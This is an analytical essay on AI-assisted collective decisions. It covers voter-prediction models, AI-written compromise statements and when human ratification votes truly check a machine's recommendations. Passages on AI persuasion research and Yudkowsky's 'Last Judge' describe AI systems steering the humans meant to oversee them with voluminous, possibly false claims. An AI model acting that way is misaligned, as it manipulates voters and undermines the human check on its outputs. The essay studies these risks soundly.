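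For every new donation, each model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives the first of m options m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and the last none. Participants also decided how much influence each group should have, on average giving the staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three staff members share the 46% and six donors share the 11%, so each staff member's model carries more than eight times the weight of a donor's.

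The system then shows a dispatcher the 12 organisations with the most points, along with each group's average ranking of them. The dispatcher, a single employee, makes the final decision. Nearly all participants liked this arrangement, because a dispatcher may have information that the models lack, such as which organisation makes peach pies. But it gives the 23 people whose models voted no further say.

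The list of 12 often left out the first choice of every group, and seven participants asked to see those first choices as well. Adding them would give the dispatcher challengers to compare with the Borda winner. It would also reveal cases in which the winner is a compromise that was no group's first choice.

To test how well the models stood in for people, Lee and colleagues asked participants another 50 questions and compared their answers with the models' predictions. Across the 14 participants with results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average. Accuracy ranged from 56% for one participant, little better than chance, to 94% for another. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had earlier put the accuracy of voter models for this food-allocation project at roughly 90%.

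The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member emphasised travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, but poverty and income when she wrote general rules. She chose the model built from her comparisons because it was closer to how she worked in practice, although she found the other model appealing as an ideal. Even a model that predicts someone's choices almost perfectly may not predict what that person would say about the policy as a whole.

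Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations would have had about 20% of the total, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers. The median journey would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The test left out the dispatcher, so it couldn't show how often a person would have overruled the models, or whether that would have made the allocation better or worse. Lee and colleagues had not yet used the system in the field but planned to.

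Lee and colleagues considered it virtually impossible for participants to gain by giving false answers, because the same model votes on many decisions that nobody can foresee. Someone who wants large organisations in general to get more food could still exaggerate that preference, as voters do on score ballots. The researchers accept that their view needs testing in real use.

The idea has since reappeared in work on AI systems built from parts that different people contribute. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests letting each contributed model rank the options in a decision and combining the rankings with the Borda rule. It also mentions weighting decisions by contribution. However, the researchers built and ran the systems themselves, and they stress that they did not put collective governance into practice.

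### Voting for people who stay away

Predictions might also help when many people abstain. In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested this by describing real voters to three language models, including details such as age, political views and preferred kinds of project, and asking the models to vote as those people would. They then compared the models' votes with the actual ballots. The data covered 306 voting scenarios from the US national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 and a participatory budgeting vote in Aarau, Switzerland.

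In the US elections, which offered two options, the models' votes agreed with people's votes 82.3% of the time. In the Aarau budget, which had many projects to choose from, agreement on individual ballots was only 5.2% for the real vote and 27.15% for an earlier survey. The models were also less consistent than people when the type of ballot changed. People's choices on different types of ballot agreed 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 72.1% for GPT-3.5, the model that matched individual voters best.

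Even 82.3% accuracy could produce the wrong winner in a close election. The errors would shift the margin by about 35 percentage points if the other 17.7% of voters all supported the same side, but would cancel out if those voters were evenly divided.

The predicted budget results came closer to people's own when the researchers added up the ballots. Under Equal Shares and another proportional rule, the winning projects were 68.8% consistent with those people had chosen, well above the figure for the greedy method. Some errors presumably cancelled out, as in the last row of the 560/440 table. But a method that can't reproduce most people's ballots gives them little reason to feel that it voted on their behalf, and the remaining differences are large enough for a vote between the predicted list and another to matter.

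Majumdar and colleagues then removed the ballots of people who seemed likely to abstain and had the models vote in their place. One test had 252 voters, and the 126 with little political engagement counted as abstainers. Removing ballots reduced agreement with the result from the full set of ballots. Under Equal Shares, the models restored up to 50% more of this lost agreement when they voted in place of 94 of these abstainers than when they voted in place of abstainers chosen at random.

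These "abstainers" had in fact voted, so the researchers could check the predictions. People who really stay at home may differ from both engaged and unengaged voters. The language models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, all far behind current ones, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. A simpler machine-learning program did slightly better than all three.

A ratification vote is a poor check on predictions about abstainers, because they may abstain again. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 residents vote, and B wins by 220 to 180. A model predicts that the other 600 prefer A by 360 to 240, so the combined total favours A by 540 to 460. The group now votes on whether to confirm A. If the same 400 people return with the same preferences, they reject A by 220 to 180, whether the predictions were right or wrong. To test the model, the group would have to persuade the 600 to vote,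 or ask a random sample of them which option they prefer.

### Writing a proposal that people can support

Language models can also write the option that goes to a vote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system for this purpose called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It combines prediction with real votes in several steps:

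1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule that is independent of clones combines these predicted rankings to choose which statements people see.
3. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner from their real rankings.
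4. They write criticisms of the winner, and the system drafts revised statements, which they rank again.
5. Finally, they say whether they prefer the winning initial statement or the winning revised one.

People's real rankings can correct the model's wrong predictions only for the statements they are shown. If the model wrongly expects a statement to be unpopular, they never see it. The predictions therefore determine the shortlist, much as a first-stage rule determines who gets into a runoff.

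The last step comes close to a ratification vote, with the initial statement as the challenger. In three groups of experiments with a total of 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply preferred the text they had seen last, the researchers ran a further experiment comparing revised statements with new ones from a version of the system that had not received the criticisms. People still preferred the revised statements.

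Tessler and colleagues also asked one person in each of 75 groups to act as mediator and write a statement, with a bonus if the group preferred it. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

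Groups that discussed the questions through the machine moved about eight percentage points closer to agreement on average. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of experiments. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. A virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population gave similar results.

Minority members made up 29% of the participants on average, but text analysis showed that they had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements. Even so, support for the majority's position grew more often than support for the minority's.

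None of this shows that the groups would have adopted the statements as decisions. People chose between two texts, with no option to keep things as they were. They may prefer one proposal to another and still reject both, as happens in votes with a default. Tessler and colleagues note that someone may also endorse a statement because it describes the group's disagreement fairly, without agreeing with all of it. That person might well vote against making the statement a rule.

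*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) builds on a model in which each member has an ideal point in a space, and coalitions form around proposals until one has majority support over the status quo. The paper uses language models to measure how far apart texts are in meaning and to suggest compromises between them. The method is intended for joint writing, such as drafting a community's constitution.

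Members would still need to vote on the result, because the software may misjudge how they will read the text. Suppose the status quo is at 0 on a line, with 40 members at 1, 30 at 4 and 30 at −3. The software drafts a compromise that it places at 1.5. That is closer than the status quo to the ideal points of 70 members, so it should pass. But if members read the text as standing at 2.1, the 40 members at 1 are slightly closer to the status quo, and the proposal fails by 70 to 30. A count based on the software's measurements would have shown it passing by 70 to 30. So far, only simulated members have accepted or rejected the system's compromises.

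Lazar and Manuali discuss two other projects that asked people about machine-written texts. In one, *Generative Social Choice* by Fish and colleagues, a model wrote a set of statements about abortion policy and matched each participant with one. 84% of participants said their statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. This is a good check on the predictions, but describing someone's view is a different task from choosing a policy for people who disagree.

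In the other project, by Konya and colleagues, participants proposed policies and rated one another's ideas, and a model drafted new policies from the statements that caused least disagreement. The organisers selected some of the policies, experts refined them, and the project ended with a public vote on each policy and on the whole set. Holding both votes was sensible, because a package can fail even when each part has majority support. But voters could judge only what the organisers had selected, and it is unclear from the description whether the result was binding.

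*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the Habermas Machine, notes that despite many demonstrations, researchers have done relatively little to measure how well language models perform in these roles.

### Letting people correct their own predictions

A group can also let people correct the predictions before the count. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) included this feature in an experiment with 181 people recruited online. Their paper, *AI and Collective Decisions*, is about losers' consent, which is when people on the losing side still accept a decision as fair.

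An AI interviewed each participant for about 45 minutes about their life and their views on the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and preference for domestic over foreign workers. A language model then read each interview and estimated, from 0 to 100, how strongly the person would support a proposal. People who used the system's visual display first voted on the proposal themselves. They then saw their predicted position on a chart with everyone else's, and could move it if they thought it was wrong. They also had to explore the experiences of three people with different views before they saw the decision.

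The researchers assigned people at random to have the interview, see the display, do both or do neither. Those who saw the display reported more trust, a better understanding of others and a stronger sense that the process was legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. The display did not consistently make people more curious about those who disagreed with them or more willing to talk to them.

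In the 560/440 example, letting people correct their own predictions could prevent the wrong result. A leads the predicted count by 524 to 476, so B wins if just 25 of the 84 people with wrong predictions notice and correct them. This depends on people checking their predictions. If only 20 correct theirs, the model still recommends A, and the group may trust the recommendation more because everyone had a chance to object.

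Fulay and colleagues measured how people felt about the decisions, but not whether the decisions matched what most people wanted. A display that makes losing easier to accept might do so whether the prediction is right or wrong. Telling these cases apart requires a vote or a comparison with people's stated views.

### Deciding which options are acceptable

A computer can also narrow the choice without picking a winner. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for deciding which options have a group's consent. Examples include the answers a chatbot may give and the manoeuvres a self-driving car may make. Each voter rates the options and says which ones are acceptable. The rule may approve any number of options, including none, and leaves the final choice to a later stage.

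Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. They test the first with a threshold, such as acceptance by half the voters. Suppose people in the 51/49 electorate accept any option they rate at 50 or more. Everyone accepts B and 51 people accept A, so both pass a 50% threshold, but only B passes a 60% one.

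To protect minorities, they adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, who showed that a group with a given share of the voters can safely have the power to block the same share of the options, but no more. Under their rule, a group of voters blocks an option if two conditions hold:

- None of them accepts it.
- The share of all options that every one of them prefers to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the electorate.

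With only A and B on the list, the 49 opponents of A just fail to block it, because they prefer 0.50 of the options to A and need more than 0.51. If C is added, and everyone rates it one point below B, the 49 prefer two of the three options to A. That share is 0.67, which is enough to block A. B and C remain acceptable, but A is eliminated even though it is the Condorcet winner.

A ratification vote after this step could only choose between B and C, so the 51 could not use it to reinstate A. Supporters of minority protection would say that this is the purpose of the rule. Still, it is awkward that adding a near copy of B decides the outcome. Dong and colleagues prefer a variant in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people accept it. They tested their rules on five existing datasets, including elections and moral judgements, and found that rules which break one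 of the three principles in theory also do so in practice.

### Which results were binding

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several levels of power that an organisation can give to a democratic process. At the lowest, the process only informs whoever is in charge. One level up, its decision takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it through an agreed procedure. Above that, the decision is binding. At the next level, the organisation also commits in advance to starting a binding process whenever a certain condition holds, which this kind of trigger requires.

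They give Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as an example of a process that informs. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a research model on the result and later used one of the clauses to train a released model.

By this standard, none of the main studies described above included a binding human vote on the software's output:

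| Work | Who judged the output | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Participants in trials, with a dispatcher to decide in actual use | Accuracy, opinions of the system, and results on past donations |
| Tessler and colleagues | Members of each discussion group | Agreement with the statements |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Nobody | Match with ballots people had already cast |
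| *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* | Simulated members | Whether coalitions formed |
| Fulay and colleagues | People who had lost the decision | Trust, understanding and perceived legitimacy |
| Dong and colleagues | Nobody | Whether rules met three principles on existing data |

None of them tested a vote triggered by a disagreement between a machine's recommendation and another count either. Such a trigger needs careful design, because two counts of the same predictions share the same errors. In the 560/440 example, the model predicts 84 people's preferences wrongly, and A wins a majority count of those predictions every time the group repeats it. A score count based on the same wrong predictions could easily favor A too, in which case Lomax's disagreement test would not detect the error.

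A better trigger would compare the predictions with answers from a random sample of people. In a large town with the same proportions as in the example, a poll of 400 residents would put support for B at about 56%, with a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points. Comparing each answer with the model's prediction for that person would give a more precise estimate. About 34 of the 400, or 8.4%, would be B supporters whom the model had misclassified as supporting A. Subtracting this 8.4% from A's predicted 52.4% gives 44% support for A, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The town could hold a binding vote whenever the corrected figure puts the recommended option behind or too close to call.

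To find out whether the trigger works, researchers would also have to hold votes on a random sample of the recommendations it doesn't flag. Otherwise they would learn how often voters reject the recommendations it flags, but not how many bad ones it misses.

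## When human approval is a real check

A majority can approve a machine's recommendation without having consented to it in any useful sense. Some voters may have misread the text, and others may have voted yes only because the default was worse. A yes amounts to consent if four conditions hold:

- Understanding: voters know what the proposal would do.
- Live alternative: the group could adopt something else, and voters know what it is.
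- Tolerable refusal: a no doesn't leave voters much worse off or simply bring the same proposal back.
- Independence: the system that made the recommendation doesn't also steer voters' judgement of it.

To work as a check, a vote must also reject bad recommendations at a higher rate than good ones. If voters rejected one in ten of each, the approved recommendations would be wrong as often as the machine's recommendations overall. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the machine was wrong.

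### Accepting wrong advice

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, deliberately created such cases. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Online texts rarely mention these details, so the language model that gave advice was almost always wrong.

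In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. When the experiment was repeated with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Another experiment also measured confidence, which rose from about 30 to 76 when AI was available, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, much like a recommendation printed on a ballot paper, and the share of declined answers fell from 35% to 1%.

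Earlier experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave included both right and wrong advice from a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone were right about 46% of the time, compared with 71% when the chatbot was right and roughly 31% when it was wrong. Of those who opened the chat in the first study, over 90% followed correct advice and about 80% followed incorrect advice. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people with access to the chatbot were more confident, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

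On these figures, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, so relying on it can be sensible. But a vote would be a poor check on its errors, because a wrong recommendation passes easily if 80% of voters follow it.

Voters may do better than this, because most people don't know the answer to a film question but usually know something about what they want. Team Mirai, a Japanese party, turns citizens' conversations with a chatbot into policy proposals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports that the party accepts the software's summary of a conversation only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. The citizen is the best judge of whether that summary is accurate. A voter who has to predict what a 40-page budget would do is in a weaker position, closer to that of someone guessing the colour of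 a uniform.

### Having an answer of one's own

People resist wrong advice much better when they already have an answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnoses, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. When the AI contradicted a person's correct initial judgement, the person kept that judgement 80% of the time. But when the AI was right and the person was wrong, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time.

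The difference from Shaw and Nave's result probably has two causes. People may open a chat window because they have no answer, and people who have already formed a view can compare the advice with it. Voters who know of a real alternative, and have thought about it before seeing the recommendation, should be more like Berger and colleagues' participants.

Even that may not be enough in a close vote. Take the 1,000 people of whom 560 prefer B and 440 prefer A, and suppose that prediction errors lead the machine to recommend A. If 20% of B's supporters defer to the recommendation, 112 people change sides and A wins by 552 to 448. People may hold on to a preference more firmly than to a diagnosis, but A still wins if only 61 people, or 11% of B's supporters, defer.

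Explanations from the AI do not reliably solve the problem. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answer. Berger and colleagues compared these with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Keeping the judgements separate was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. The three in which it was less accurate all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task at which people on their own were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

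### The cost of saying no

Voters may approve almost any proposal when the default is unattractive, as the agenda-setter model shows. Less obviously, people may fail to refuse even when refusing carries no penalty. Some participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Anyone with a less than even chance of being right would have done better, on average, to decline.

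Reminding people of the money at stake before every question had some effect. They consulted the AI 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, and the share of declined answers rose from 2% to 8%. Without AI, people facing the same stakes declined 41% of the time. Consent therefore requires that people can refuse without losing much, but that doesn't make them notice when they should refuse.

Voting no has other drawbacks that the experiment left out. It may delay a payment people need, or make the voter look disloyal in a committee that votes by show of hands. Someone who distrusts the machine but can't say what is wrong with its proposal may also feel obliged to approve it. Letting voters send a proposal back for more information would give such people a third option.

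### When the machine makes its own case

A system that can write a proposal can also argue for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are. The researchers, several from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rate their agreement again.

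AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

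The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Whether the claims were true mattered little. The share of false claims was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

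This is a serious problem for a ratification vote, because a voter who can't tell true claims from false ones can't use the machine's arguments to judge its proposal. But the researchers had told the models to persuade, which a town need not do. The participants were also paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and a real campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters.

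The effect had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A gap between the machine's campaign and the vote should therefore weaken the campaign's influence, although this follow-up can't show how much would remain after two or three weeks.

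### Rules that put a human in charge

Many governments already require a person to supervise an algorithm's decisions. Green (2021; final version 2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people generally couldn't provide the oversight the policies expected of them. Yet Green also found that the policies made it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

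Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and approve or reject it. This moves the human check from individual decisions to the whole system, whose record people can examine over many cases. But the process still ends with an approval, so the same four conditions apply.

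Some later research supports Green's first point. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. That is worse than intervening at random, because it concentrates corrections on the more accurate recommendations.

Courts provide evidence that human approval can be a real check. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, so they were not approving them automatically. Another study in the review found that some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. But the review also reports that defendants' race, age and employment predicted when judges departed from algorithmic advice on sentencing, with Black defendants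 receiving longer sentences. Frequent refusals show that people are using their own judgement, but that judgement may be biased.

Green's second point is harder to test, but surveys suggest why it matters. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment from 2020 in which people found decisions less legitimate when AI was involved, though they found them more legitimate when AI supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss residents before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Between early 2022 and summer 2023, support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI not acceptable at all rose from 23% to 30%.

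The Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would like their communities to make decisions. Almost half (49.7%) wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to decide. The participants were mostly young internet users, so the figures don't represent any country's population.

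So people seem to want the last word, and accept AI more readily when they think a person has it. None of these surveys addressed whether the human check would catch a mistake. An agency could gain most of the added acceptance by offering a vote that never changes anything, which is the false reassurance that worried Green.

### Submitting proposals until one passes

Suppose 45% of a town supports a proposal, but turnout and recent events move each result up or down by about four points. If these movements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four points, the proposal has about a 10% chance of passing on any given day. If its backers can try again after each defeat, the chance that it passes at least once in k independent attempts is

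1 − (1 − 0.1)^k.

For ten attempts, this is 65%. The proposal is now more likely than not to pass, although a majority opposed it throughout.

The result depends on the attempts being independent, which votes by the same people on similar proposals are not. At the opposite extreme, the electorate has a fixed opinion that the backers don't know, and will give the same answer every time. In between, half of all proposals might have a 20% chance each time and the other half none:

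| Attempts | Independent 10% chances | Half have a 20% chance, half have none | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 16 | 81% | 49% | 10% |

Repetition can also hurt a proposal. Support for British Columbia's proposed voting system fell sharply between its two referendums, and Chileans rejected a second draft constitution after rejecting the first. Still, the rules favour the proposer if only a yes is permanent, because opponents have to win every time. Software increases that advantage, since it can write a new version within minutes of a defeat and aim it at the voters who came closest to saying yes.

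A revised proposal is sometimes better than the one that was voted down. A group that forbids resubmission would lose compromises that the first defeat made possible, so it needs a way to tell whether a proposal has improved or is just getting another chance to pass by luck.

### More votes and tired voters

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, political scientist David Altman (2026) expects AI to make citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent. He argues that most ideas used to stay off the ballot because getting on it required legal expertise and a large signature campaign. Language models can now draft a law quickly, and campaign software can find the people most likely to sign a petition. Models can then generate a different argument for each voter, so people no longer take part in a common debate.

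This forecast may overestimate how many votes would follow. Governments can raise the number of signatures required, and although software can make signatures easier to collect, people still have to sign. Governments initiated two of Altman's examples of hurried votes, Hungary's 2025 consultation on Ukraine's accession to the European Union and Qatar's 2024 constitutional referendum, so rushed votes evidently don't depend on AI. His case is stronger for organisations that vote online, where putting a proposal to members costs almost nothing.

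More votes could cause voter fatigue, where people stop voting or vote less carefully because they are asked too often. If reading a proposal properly takes 20 minutes, reading a hundred a year takes more than 33 hours. Most people would skip some votes or follow a recommendation, and the most convenient recommendation would probably come from the system that wrote the proposals.

Voter fatigue matters most when it affects one side more than the other, because uneven turnout can reverse a close result. An organised campaign reminds supporters to vote each time, while opponents must keep voting to defend a decision they thought they had already made.

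The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Turnout usually drops from American primaries to their runoffs, but fatigue is only one possible reason. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 48.7% said a main reason they stayed out of community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. Bringing a proposal back a month after people vote it down gives them good reason to believe this.

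### The last judge

The extreme case is a single yes or no on everything a machine has concluded about what people want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a very powerful AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would then act where these predicted wishes strongly agree. Before starting it for good, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

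Yudkowsky wants such a check mainly because the system might work as designed and still do harm. His general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do, and parts that work well separately may fail together. He would let the judge stop the system but not adjust its result, because anyone who could adjust it would be imposing their own wishes on everyone else.

One reason he gives against the check is that a judge might reject a good future out of prejudice. An American from 1800 would have found much of the America of 2000 shocking, including changes that later generations were glad of, and any good future is likely to contain something that horrifies people today. He asks whether people from the past should have a veto over the future. He leaves open whether a Last Judge would be necessary, and thinks it would be hard to set one up safely.

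The proposal does badly on all four conditions. The judge may not understand the outcome, and Yudkowsky admits he would get some of the moral questions wrong himself. The only alternative is to switch the system off. He says that a refusal before the system starts leaves humanity no worse off, but he also expected careless AI projects to destroy humanity otherwise, so refusing could do great harm. The judge would also depend on the machine for the description of the future and any arguments for it. If text conversations with today's models can change so many minds, a judge facing a far more capable system would need a lot of protection.

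A single bit also carries no explanation, so after a no, the programmers know that something is wrong but not what. They can try a different starting point, and Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts. Choosing among three options gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, and choosing among 16 would give them four bits. He says that searching through many acceptable solutions for one that suits the programmers would be like gerrymandering. The table above gives another reason to limit attempts. If a bad design had an independent 10% chance of getting past the judge, at least one would get through 27% of the time in three attempts and 81% of the time in 16.

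A later essay, *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI*, argues that the off switch is not a reason to postpone the question of what such an AI should aim for, because no existing proposal removes the danger of choosing a bad aim. Similarly, a town that relies on its residents to reject bad recommendations still needs a machine that makes good ones.

### Which remedy helps with which condition

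Four changes to the procedure would each help with different conditions:

| Remedy | Condition it mainly addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently computed challenger | Live alternative | Both methods may make the same mistake |
| Published reasons and counts | Understanding | The reasons may themselves mislead |
| Limit on resubmission | Tolerable refusal | The limit may block an improved proposal |
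| Citizens' panel before the vote | Understanding and independence | The panel may rely on the same system for its information |

An independent challenger comes from different data and a different method. Berger and colleagues' procedure, in which a second person decides only if the first person and the AI disagree, shows what independence can add. Suppose people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. The procedure is then right with probability

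ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a.

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right. With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the total is 82.6%, better than a person or the AI alone. With h = 0.5 and the same a, it falls to 65%, well below the AI's 80%.

Across the ten datasets, this procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. In practice, though, cases that mislead a machine often mislead people too. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who had the AI as an adviser kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The procedure gained 10.4 points when the AI was right, which was in 77% of cases, and lost 11.9 points when it was wrong. On these figures, the advantage disappears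 if accepting a wrong recommendation is about three times as harmful as missing a right one. A group facing that sort of risk should hold a vote even when the two methods agree.

Published reasons and counts help voters see what they are approving. The counts should include how many people the software predicted instead of asking, and how the challenger did. Publishing the reasons and counts may also make losing easier to accept, as Fulay and colleagues found with their display. Given what Hackenburg and colleagues found about volume, the organisers should keep the machine's statement no longer than its opponents' and have someone else check the facts in both. A personalised report on how a decision would affect each household needs the same care. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 77.2% said such a report from an AI would make them more likely to take part, which would give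 whoever controls the report considerable influence.

Limiting resubmission makes it harder to pass a rejected proposal by putting it to a vote repeatedly. The simplest limit is a waiting period, which Altman also recommends between an initiative's qualification and the vote, to leave time for debate. A group could go further and require a proposal to win two votes held some months apart. If a proposal has an independent 10% chance of winning each vote, this requirement lowers its chance of passing within ten attempts from 65% to less than 10%. A proposal with a 90% chance of winning each vote would still pass on the first attempt 81% of the time. Some of the effect of any persuasion would also wear off before the second vote. But everyone would have to vote twice, which makes fatigue worse. A less demanding rule would let a rejected proposal return early only if a random sample of residents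 clearly preferred the new text to the old one.

A citizens' panel gives a few randomly chosen people time to deliberate, which most voters lack. In a district of Seoul, fifty residents chosen by lot recently discussed climate policy, while software sorted and summarised comments from other citizens. Participants at the Cooperative AI Foundation's workshop believed such assemblies work because people reflect, listen and change their minds. This is the opinion of people who work in the field. A fair test would compare voters who received a panel's findings with voters who didn't.

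Fifty people are too few to represent the electorate. If 56% of a town prefers B, support for B in a random panel of 50 would often fall anywhere from 42% to 70%. The panel's verdict shouldn't replace the vote, but its members can question the people who built the system, hear from supporters of the challenger and write a short statement for every voter. They need staff and information from outside the system under review, because otherwise the system would influence the panel and, through its statement, the voters.
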